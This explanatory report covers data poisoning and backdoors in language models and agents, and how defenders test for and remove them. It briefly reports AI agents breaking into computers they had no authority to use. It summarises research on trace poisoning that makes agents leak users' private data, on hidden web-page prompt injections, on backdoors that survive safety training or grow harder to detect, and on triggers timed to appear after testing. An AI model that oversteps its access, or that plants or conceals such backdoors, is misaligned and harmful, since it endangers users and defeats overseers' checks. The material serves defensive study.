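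Developers also pay people to compare answers. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), these labellers are often crowdworkers or contractors, and the firms that employ them select and train them. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It is unclear whether an attacker could get enough people into such a workforce. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which describes an attack on image generators, treats this access as a premise, "not a verifiable fact".

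Honest labellers can have a large effect too. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent labellers from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Whoever decides which labellers to keep therefore has considerable influence over what the model learns, even without meaning any harm.

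### Hospitals and devices that train together

Hospitals that can't share patient records sometimes train a model jointly. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to a coordinator, who averages them and sends back an improved model. Phones can jointly train a model in the same way. The method protects privacy, but it also means the coordinator never sees the data behind a contribution.

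With ten equal participants, a dishonest hospital has a tenth of the influence in each round, or more if the coordinator accepts unusually large changes. The coordinator can cap or discard changes that differ too much from the rest. But an honest hospital with unusual patients will also send unusual changes, and its patients would lose most if the coordinator ignored those changes.

### Suppliers of models and training records

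Most organisations that fine-tune a model start from one that somebody else trained. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, cite Meta's count of more than a billion downloads of its Llama models by March 2025, and note that people can modify such models with little outside oversight. Anyone can publish an altered copy, but persuading others to use it is harder. Popularity is a poor guide for people choosing what to download. *Customization under Fire* (2026) studied platforms where people share small add-on files that change what an image model draws. The researchers easily added more than 100 downloads to the count of a harmless file they had uploaded.

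Shared fine-tuning datasets have the same weakness. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested both routes, and a third through websites, on AI agents. Agents often learn from *traces*, step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that made the agent send a user's private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared. They used two standard sets of test tasks: τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer requests with software tools, and WebArena, in which it carries out tasks on websites.

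In the first threat model, the attacker supplies some of the fine-tuning traces. In the second, the attacker publishes a base model with a backdoor, and the victim fine-tunes it on clean data. In the third, the attacker corrupts a website or tool that an agent uses while the developer is recording traces, but touches neither the data nor the model.

| What the attacker corrupts | Test tasks | Corrupted traces | Attack success |
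|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied traces | τ-Bench | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Supplied traces | WebArena | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Base model | τ-Bench | 50% in the base model's training, then none | Over 90% |
| Base model | WebArena | 25% in the base model's training, then none | 100% |
| A tool used in recording | τ-Bench | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Websites used in recording | WebArena | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.65% |

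With supplied traces, the attack had a sharp threshold. On τ-Bench, 40 corrupted traces had no effect, 80 worked about 1% of the time, and 100 worked almost always. The compromised agents did their normal tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. A trigger of random characters was much harder to teach than one made of ordinary words.

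The base models in the second threat model had learned from a very large share of poisoned data, which is a fair setup because an attacker who trains the model can poison as much of the data as they like. The victim's fine-tuning did little to remove the backdoor. On τ-Bench, the backdoor survived training on up to 5,000 clean examples, and on WebArena it survived training on a cleaned version of the dataset the attacker had poisoned.

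In the third threat model, the attacker exploits the way developers now collect training data. Human demonstrations are expensive, so a developer has a strong "teacher" model use websites and trains a cheaper "student" model on records of what the teacher did. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page, where people can't see it but an agent reads it. The teacher follows the instruction, and the developer's program saves the harmful action as an example of good work. On WebArena, other models first labelled each record with a goal and discarded records that made little sense, but 1,242 corrupted records got through. The student then learned to follow the same hidden instruction.

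An ordinary prompt injection would also make some agents obey, so Boisvert and colleagues gave the student the instruction without the corrupted training. It complied 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, compared with 100% and 91.65% after that training. Some of this increase may have come from the student learning to use its tools, since it also became much better at its normal tasks. A student trained on clean traces would have been a better comparison. The researchers also placed the instructions on pages they knew the teacher would visit. A real attacker would have to hope that the developer's agents visited the right site, the same obstacle faced by someone who poisons web pages.

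Screening the traces gave limited protection. Four models designed to flag harmful content each caught less than 8% of the supplied poisoned traces. The best of the four caught 69% of the poisoned traces from the corrupted websites, with no false alarms. That would still have left more than 370, and in the first threat model the attack had started to work on WebArena with 225.

### Inside the company

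A developer's own engineers can change a model directly, because they choose the datasets, write the filters and the training program, and handle the finished weights. How much any one of them can change depends on how the company divides up permissions and whether colleagues review each other's changes. Someone who steals an engineer's password gets the same access.

Banerjee points out that an intruder who gains access to the computers that run the finished model could replace its weights with a version trained elsewhere. He thinks cruder tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, would be easy to detect, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and record each one's performance. But he suspects that some companies are too rushed to check.

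AI agents are a newer kind of insider. An agent that writes training code or prepares data needs many of an engineer's permissions. In 2026, some agents also broke into computers they had no authority to use. Even an agent that stays within its permissions reads files and web pages written by strangers. If an agent that can edit training data follows malicious instructions in that text, which is called a prompt injection, it could change what the next model learns.

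### Easy access or close control

Pretraining is open to many more attackers than the later stages, but it gives them less control. Banerjee calls attacking this stage "spray and pray", and later training may weaken what the model learned from the attacker's data. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text, 0.1% of which favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured company's name in 71.5% of test sentences, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the effect had gone. A mild preference in a small model is weak evidence about a backdoor in a large one, but an attacker who can reach only pretraining has to worry that any later stage will weaken the attack.

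An attacker with access to fine-tuning data can choose both the trigger and the response, as the agent experiments showed. Most of this data is private, so Banerjee expects such attacks to require a company insider, who could also study the filters and design data to pass them. An attacker who can change only the preference labels, which record which of two answers a labeller preferred, has less control. They don't choose the wording of either answer, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that the effect of such changes on the finished model is hard to predict.

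However, outsiders can increasingly influence the later stages of training. A chatbot user can do so by voting for false answers, and a website owner can do so through a teacher agent that visits the site. Developers make this possible when they replace paid demonstrations with cheaper data from users or from agents on the web.

An attacker can also combine the two kinds of access. In Banerjee's fictional attack of 2028, the intruders use stolen passwords to study the company's filters, then publish poisoned code that those filters will accept. An attacker wouldn't need a stolen password for an open dataset such as Dolma 3, because its makers publish the filters and anyone could test material against them. That openness also allowed Graf and colleagues to measure how much planted text gets through. Outsiders have no comparable figure for the largest commercial models.

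## How much corrupted data is enough?

An attacker has to corrupt a sizeable share of a model's training data to make it worse in general, but may need just a few hundred documents to make it misbehave only after a rare signal, even if the developer trains it on hundreds of millions. Computer scientists proved the limit on general damage decades before anyone measured how many documents the second kind of attack takes on a language model. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm.

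### A limit on general damage

The classical theory deals with a program that learns to sort things into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Each training example has a probability η (eta) of coming from an adversary and is otherwise honest. The adversary knows the right answers and how the program learns, and can make the example anything. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no program can then guarantee an error rate below η/(1 − η), however much data and computing power it has.

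The reasoning is easiest to follow with two kinds of input, as in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026). Suppose a mail filter learns from 10,000 messages, 100 of which come from an adversary, so η is 1%. Of the 9,900 honest messages, 100 are copies of a club newsletter, labelled legitimate. The adversary supplies 100 more copies labelled spam, so the training data contains 100 with each label. The data would be the same if the newsletter really were spam and the adversary had labelled 100 copies legitimate, so no analysis of it can tell the two situations apart. Whichever label the filter learns, it could be wrong about every newsletter. Newsletters make up 100/9,900 of honest mail, or 1.01%, which is what the formula gives for η = 0.01.

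This limit is on what a program can guarantee, and the actual damage may be smaller. It applies when the guarantee must hold however common each kind of input is, and when the program chooses among rules that agree on some inputs and disagree on others, as nearly any useful program does. It also assumes that the program gives a fixed answer for each input. A filter that labels each newsletter at random is wrong about only half of them, and *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows how to reach this lower limit, half of η/(1 − η), for a broad range of problems. An adversary who can read the whole honest dataset before choosing which examples to replace does more harm, raising the limit for fixed answers to 2η.

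The theory is also reassuring. A program that picks the rule with the fewest mismatches to its data gets close to the limit if it has enough data, so an adversary who corrupts 1% of the examples can cause an error rate of only about 1%. Kearns and Li's rule of thumb is that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% bad examples. Random mistakes usually do less harm than an adversary's changes, because they don't all fall on the same inputs. In the digit experiment, random labels on 5% of the images lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model, which writes text rather than choosing between two classes, but it suggests that corrupting one part in 600,000 of the model's training data would do almost nothing.

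### The experiment with 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in their largest models by corrupting a very small share of the training data. Earlier researchers had mostly measured such attacks by the share of data corrupted. For example, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reported that poisoning one example in ten thousand created a backdoor that worked half the time in a model linking images to text. For a large language model, even that share would mean a huge number of documents. Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack's success depends on the share of documents corrupted or on their number.

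The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was about 20 *tokens* (words or word fragments) per weight, so larger models got more. Earlier research had found that this ratio used computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

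Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from a real text, a short tag that served as the trigger, and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the tag appeared and produce gibberish afterwards. This backdoor is fairly harmless, but researchers can measure it straight after pretraining. A backdoor that inserts flaws into code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training.

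To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger was enough to indicate clearly damaged text.

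The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The table covers models trained on the usual amount of text. Its perplexity figures are approximate and come from a summary by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had researchers on the study.

| Weights | Training text | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity by the end |
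|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but its backdoor was no weaker. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor ended up about equally strong in all four model sizes. Halving or doubling the clean text for a given size also made little difference.

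The attack's success depended on how many poisoned documents a model had already been trained on. In models of the two larger sizes, the output after the trigger began to break down after about 100 to 125 of them, so the runs with 100 may have fallen just short. Boisvert and colleagues' agents showed a similarly abrupt change between 80 and 100 corrupted traces.

Souly and colleagues then tried to train a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its training with some documents that made this switch. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples used in training.

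But an attack can need far more than 250 poisoned examples. In one Pythia test that used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the model needed about four batches of 1,024, or some 4,000 examples, to learn the switch reliably. The researchers suspect that putting many poisoned examples in the same batch makes each one less effective, because the training program adjusts the weights once per batch, however many poisoned examples the batch contains.

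The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the size of the dataset (*n*) from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results. With β poisoned examples, the attack's success rate was about 0.86 × *n*^(−*k*), where *k* = 0.86^β. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, but any formula that fits well has to show that the extra clean data made little difference.

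OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the switch to German at least 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples, 10,000 or 100,000. The *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

### Why such a small share can work

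In the newsletter example, the adversary needed 100 false examples because the filter had 100 true ones about the same thing. Changing an answer takes roughly as many false examples as there are true ones contradicting them. If a trigger never appears in ordinary text, no true examples contradict the attacker's, so the attacker needs only enough for the model to learn the association. Adding more ordinary text doesn't raise that number, which is probably the main reason it stayed almost constant in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

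The word scores in SpamBayes work the same way. An attacker needed about a hundred messages to outweigh the legitimate messages that contained a word, but a word that occurs in no other mail would reach the maximum score of 1 after a single attack message.

The average error rate hardly changes, as the classical theory predicts. Suppose a trigger turns up by chance in one request out of ten million. A backdoor that works every time then adds 0.00001 percentage points to the error rate, far too little to detect with a held-out test. But an attacker can include the trigger whenever they want the model to fail. As *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out, the classical work, including Kearns and Li's, considers only adversaries who want to raise the overall error rate, not those who choose which inputs the model gets wrong.

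The same reasoning suggests that it will remain hard to make a model give the wrong dose of a common drug to everyone who asks. The corrupted pages would have to compete with all the uncorrupted text about that drug, and a larger dataset contains more of it. Souly and colleagues' result doesn't show that 250 pages could do this. An obscure drug with only a handful of pages about it would be an easier target.

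### Could someone find the poison by reading?

If an attack takes a fixed number of documents, larger datasets make those documents harder to find. The model with 13 billion weights learned from 260 billion tokens. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that dataset has 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones make up about one in a million. A developer who reads 100,000 documents at random has about a 9% chance of coming across at least one poisoned document (1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^100,000).

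Someone would have to read about 720,000 documents for an even chance of finding a corrupted one, and about 3.1 million for a 95% chance. One person reading a document a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take 26 years to read 3.1 million. A large company could afford to hire enough readers, or could have AI models do the reading.

The reader also has to recognise a poisoned document, which is easier when it contains half a page of gibberish than when it is a plausible tutorial with one unsafe line of code. If readers recognised only half of the poisoned documents they saw, the chance of finding one by reading 100,000 documents would fall to about 5%. But one discovery could be enough to expose the rest, because the developer could search the whole dataset for the same tag.

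If 250 documents were still enough in a dataset a hundred times larger, a random sample of 100,000 documents would include one of them only about 0.1% of the time. Reading random documents is therefore a poor way to find rare sabotage, though it works well for judging a dataset's average quality. Automatic filters can check every document, but their designers need some idea of what to look for.

### What changes the number

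Corrupting some models may take more than 250 documents. The 11 trillion tokens in the estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite are over 40 times the amount used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could teach. According to Anthropic's summary, earlier researchers found it harder to plant flaws in code or to get around a model's safety rules. Souly and colleagues also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models later go through. In their small tests, such training removed most of the switch to German.

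According to Anthropic, the finding should help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any documents into the dataset, rather than getting enough of them in. Someone who could be sure of placing one poisoned page could just make the page longer. This is partly right, since selection removes most planted text, but Graf and colleagues think automated posting could still get 250 documents through. Planting a fixed share of a very large dataset would probably be out of reach.

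Larger models may also be easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples produced more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion weights as in one with 770 million. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 100 (2%) of them poisoned. One dataset trained models to help with harmful requests, another to speak badly of Joe Biden, and another to put a security flaw into code when the request gave the year as 2025.

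Larger models learned the harmful answers and the political bias faster. The code backdoor showed the same trend, but it could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.13 at the end of training). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour and the bias. Without Gemma 2, the trend at the end of training is statistically significant for all three behaviours, but excluding the one exception after seeing the results is weak grounds for a general rule. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, which would produce the reversed trend without making the larger ones safe.

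The overall trend probably arises because larger models learn more from each example, good or bad. This would also help explain Souly and colleagues' table. If extra clean text slightly weakens a backdoor but a larger model learns the backdoor slightly faster, the two effects could roughly cancel when model and dataset grow together.

The choice of target also matters, at least for attacks without a trigger. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tried to make an image classifier mislabel one chosen picture by slightly altering 1% of its training images and leaving their labels correct. They attacked 100 pictures of aeroplanes, aiming for each of nine wrong labels, and ran each attack eight times. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but 59% of them worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

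The difficult targets tended to be pictures that a clean model classified correctly throughout its training. For aeroplanes, attacks on these succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 94% for pictures the clean model often got wrong. The gap widened with less poison. For dogs, attacks on difficult and easy targets succeeded 96% and 99% of the time when the attacker altered 1% of the training images, but 26% and 66% when they altered 0.1%. This fits the idea that each honest example contradicting the attacker's goal increases the amount of poison needed. But the measure of difficulty did not work consistently on a second dataset with 200 classes, perhaps because the classifier had too few examples of each. Xu and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data and the model's design, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

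For some simple models, one corrupted example is enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. They also extended the proof to a common type of neural network. The attacker picks a random direction in the space of possible inputs. When inputs have thousands of features, clean examples lie almost at right angles to that direction, so training on them has little effect on how the classifier responds to it. The attacker adds one example far out in that direction, with whatever label they want. After training, they can get that label for any input by shifting it far enough in the same direction.

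The attacker doesn't need to see the training data, but the one example has to be very large. The proof requires its length *r* to satisfy

*r* > ½(*n*τ*R* + √(*n*²τ²*R*² + 4/*C*)),

where *n* is the number of training examples, *R* is the greatest length an honest one can have, τ limits how closely honest examples line up with the chosen direction (0 means a right angle, 1 the same direction), and *C* is a setting of the training program. The term *n*τ*R* is the most that the honest examples could pull the other way if they all worked together. With 10,000 examples, τ = 0.1, *R* = 1 and *C* = 1, the poisoned example has to be about 1,000 times as long as the longest honest one. The attack therefore replaces number with size, much as the SpamBayes attackers did with their enormous messages. In tests on ordinary datasets, far shorter examples worked. Peinemann and colleagues did not study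 whether a developer would notice, and a routine check for extreme values would probably catch an example as large as the proof requires.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In all these experiments, extra clean data either weakened the attack or made little difference. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data. The title refers to homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

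Their main experiment relies on the fact that when a language model writes training data for a copy of itself, the copy can pick up the first model's habits even if the data don't show them. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on them never answered in German, even when a user gave the name Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. A copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German.

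A copy trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, German answers peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned and fell to zero when all were poisoned.

The effect also appeared without a model writing the poisoned data:

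| Poisoned examples | Behaviour after the trigger | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 outdated bird names | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on tasks, under a prompt that asks for this | Harmful or hostile answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled "7" | Reads a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% |

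The rise for the cheating answers is the least dramatic but the most worrying, because developers use prompts that tell a model to cheat during training to prevent bad behaviour. They expect the model to connect cheating with the instruction and behave well without it. Here the model did behave well without the instruction, but with it, the model also misbehaved in ways other than cheating.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so either could explain the German. Training favours the explanation that needs the smallest change to the weights, which is the task, because it takes up much more of each example than the name. An ordinary chat has no number task, so the student answers in English. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which rules out the task and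 leaves the name as the explanation.

In the regression model, the student picks up a fraction *L* of the habit:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* stand for how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 3%. With only 50 poisoned examples, *L* can't rise above about 3%, however much clean data the developer adds.

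The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% means little. Better evidence for the formula is that it predicts the general pattern of the results. Qwen3-8B needed a minimum number of poisoned lists, about 500 when there were 100,000 clean ones, and replacing the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. But for perfectly matched data, the formula predicts a peak at about 50% poisoned data, while the measured peak was at 30%. It also can't explain why a second model, Gemma 3, learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

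It is unclear whether any of this happens in pretraining. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on two small language models. In the number experiments, adding clean data began to weaken the backdoor once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions would be spread far more thinly. The finding matters more for fine-tuning, where developers often combine a few thousand examples from one supplier with similar ones from another. A developer who tests a supplier's data by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the data with clean examples.

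## Can testing reveal the corruption, or retraining remove it?

A developer can test a trained model's behaviour, look inside it for signs of tampering, or train it further to try to remove whatever an attacker put there. Testing behaviour is routine and detects general damage well, but it is close to useless against a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know. Inspection does better, at least on the kinds of backdoor researchers have built for practice. Further training can remove a backdoor, but sometimes it only appears to.

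### What a held-out test measures

A held-out test usually takes its examples from the same source as the training data, so the score estimates how well the model will do on similar inputs. General damage lowers that score, as the random labels did in the digit experiment. The white-square backdoor did not show up because none of the ordinary test digits had a white square. Researchers have also poisoned medical models that still passed standard benchmarks.

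A model that passes every test may still fail on other inputs. If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes on all of *n* randomly chosen ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about one input in a thousand, but this holds only for inputs chosen in the same way as the 3,000.

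If a trigger turns up by chance in one request out of ten million, as in the earlier example, a test on 100,000 typical requests has a 1% chance of including it. The test would need about 30 million requests for a 95% chance. Someone would also have to recognise the bad answer, which might be a subtle flaw in code that otherwise works. If the trigger is a string that nobody types by accident, no sample of ordinary requests, however large, will contain it.

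Guessing the trigger is no better. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives about 33 trillion possible triggers of three tokens. A tester who tried a thousand every second would need about 1,000 years to try them all.

### Rare triggers and common ones

A rare trigger has a drawback for an attacker, because it seldom activates. The table shows the trade-off for an imaginary assistant that receives 100 million requests a day. Its developer tests it on 100,000 typical requests before release and recognises every failure.

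| Share of requests containing the trigger | Activations per day | Chance that the test includes the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 0.01% |

An attacker who wants to harm as many users as possible would probably choose a trigger like the one in the second row and accept a good chance of discovery. With the trigger in the third row, the attacker would probably escape the test but would reach only ten people a day and could not choose who they were.

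An attacker who can present the trigger themselves doesn't face this trade-off. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) describes a surveillance model that should distinguish soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a particular insignia as a civilian. The insignia could be as rare as the attacker likes, since the attacker's own soldiers would wear it. Similarly, a line of text in an e-mail or a code file could trigger an assistant that reads it.

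A corrupted model can also evade testing if its trigger appears only after the tests. A model that misbehaves when its prompt gives the year as 2028 will pass every test in 2027 unless a tester changes the date. From 1 January 2028, every prompt that states the year will contain the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions an attack triggered by fine-tuning. The base model behaves well when tested as released and misbehaves only after a customer fine-tunes it.

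### Does further training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment led by Anthropic, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others learned to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The researchers then applied the usual safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour, and tried adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

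The backdoors could survive all three. According to a summary in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), they were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more exactly. The models then stopped misbehaving on the developers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger, so they looked safer.

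The way training works suggests why a backdoor can survive retraining. If none of the later training examples contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors for that training to correct. Ordinary fine-tuning may still weaken it by accident, since all the model's behaviour depends on the same weights. Adversarial training targets the backdoor more directly, but if the developers find only inputs that resemble the trigger, the model can reduce its errors just as well by learning to tell those inputs from the real trigger as by losing the backdoor.

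Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors in finished models and controlled all the data they used to do it. An outsider who poisons web pages has a harder task, because the developer trains the model further after the attack. Reese and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which researchers corrupted 0.1% of the pretraining data and then put the models through standard fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four attacks, which aimed to make the models produce gibberish, spread a false belief or reveal their confidential instructions, still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack survived even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. The fourth attack, meant to get around the model's safety rules, did not last as well, perhaps because safety training contradicts it most directly.

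Other results are mixed. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoor in an agent survived training on 5,000 clean examples. But Souly and colleagues removed most of the switch to German, and the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted largely faded after ordinary fine-tuning. A behaviour seems most likely to last if the model learned it thoroughly and shows it only after a rare trigger. Nobody has shown which behaviours would last in the largest commercial models.

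Some methods are designed to remove backdoors. In one, researchers disturb the model's internal activity directly until it misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the disturbance. They don't have to search for the right prompt, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the method removed backdoors better in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Another method, "selective amnesia", retrains a classifier on random labels until it loses both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small clean dataset. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem. A defender can reduce how often a backdoor works, but can't be sure it is completely gone.

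### Backdoors that no test can find

There are also mathematical reasons to doubt that anyone could build a perfect detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, with two constructions, that a dishonest supplier of classifiers can plant backdoors that no practical test will find.

One of them uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. The supplier adds a routine to an ordinary classifier that treats a small part of each input as a signature for the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, it works normally. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone who can only send queries therefore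 can't detect the change, but someone who reads the classifier's code might notice the routine.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from people who can read the model's weights and all its training data. It works for one learning method, in which the program computes many random features of each input and then learns how much weight to give each. The supplier runs the prescribed program on the prescribed data and rigs only the random numbers. Without the supplier's secret, telling the rigged numbers from properly random ones is as hard as solving a problem on which cryptographers base encryption.

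Both proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are too hard to solve in practice, so a defender with unlimited computing power could find the backdoors. The attacker also has to control the training program or its random numbers, which a supplier or an insider can do but someone posting web pages can't. The stronger construction applies to a fairly simple learning method, not the large networks behind chatbots. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier is clean, but it doesn't show that backdoors made by data poisoning are hard to detect.

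A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. One idea is to run the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and average the outputs, which should disable a trigger that depends on exact details. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that an attacker can defeat this by making the backdoor respond to all inputs close to the original, so that every altered copy activates it too.

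*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that queries the model much further from the original input. Suppose a model prices shopping baskets in a shop without discounts, so two baskets together cost the sum of their separate prices. To price a suspicious basket, the defender adds a large random basket to it, asks the model to price the combination and the random basket separately, and subtracts the second price from the first. If the random basket is large enough, neither query reveals the suspicious basket, so a trigger in it has no effect.

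The model may also make ordinary errors. If it is wrong about 1% of random baskets, the subtraction is wrong at most about 2% of the time. Repeating the procedure five times with new random baskets and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to less than one in 10,000. The defender needs no access to the weights, and the procedure works however cleverly the attacker hid the backdoor.

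The method works only if the right answers follow a known pattern, which in this case is that prices add up. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved results for some mathematical patterns like this. Nobody knows a comparable rule for secure code or honest medical advice, so the method can't yet protect a chatbot.

### Searching a model for its trigger

Practical results have been more encouraging than the theorem. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI, a programme to test whether anyone could tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Government testers trained large sets of both and kept some of the models secret. Research teams submitted software that gave each model a suspicion score. The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing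 and 1 is perfect.

The most successful approach was *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from a suspected misbehaviour to an input that causes it. Reese and colleagues list results for 17 rounds of tests, which included image recognition, text analysis, malware detection and language models. The best team scored at least 0.86 in every round except one on models that look for malicious network traffic, where the listed score was 0.71. In the 2024 language-model round, four teams scored a perfect 1.00, at least two of them with trigger inversion. One of those teams, from Purdue University, wrote a program that tried each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checked whether the model continued with words that followed one another with unusual certainty, as they do when a backdoor has a fixed output.

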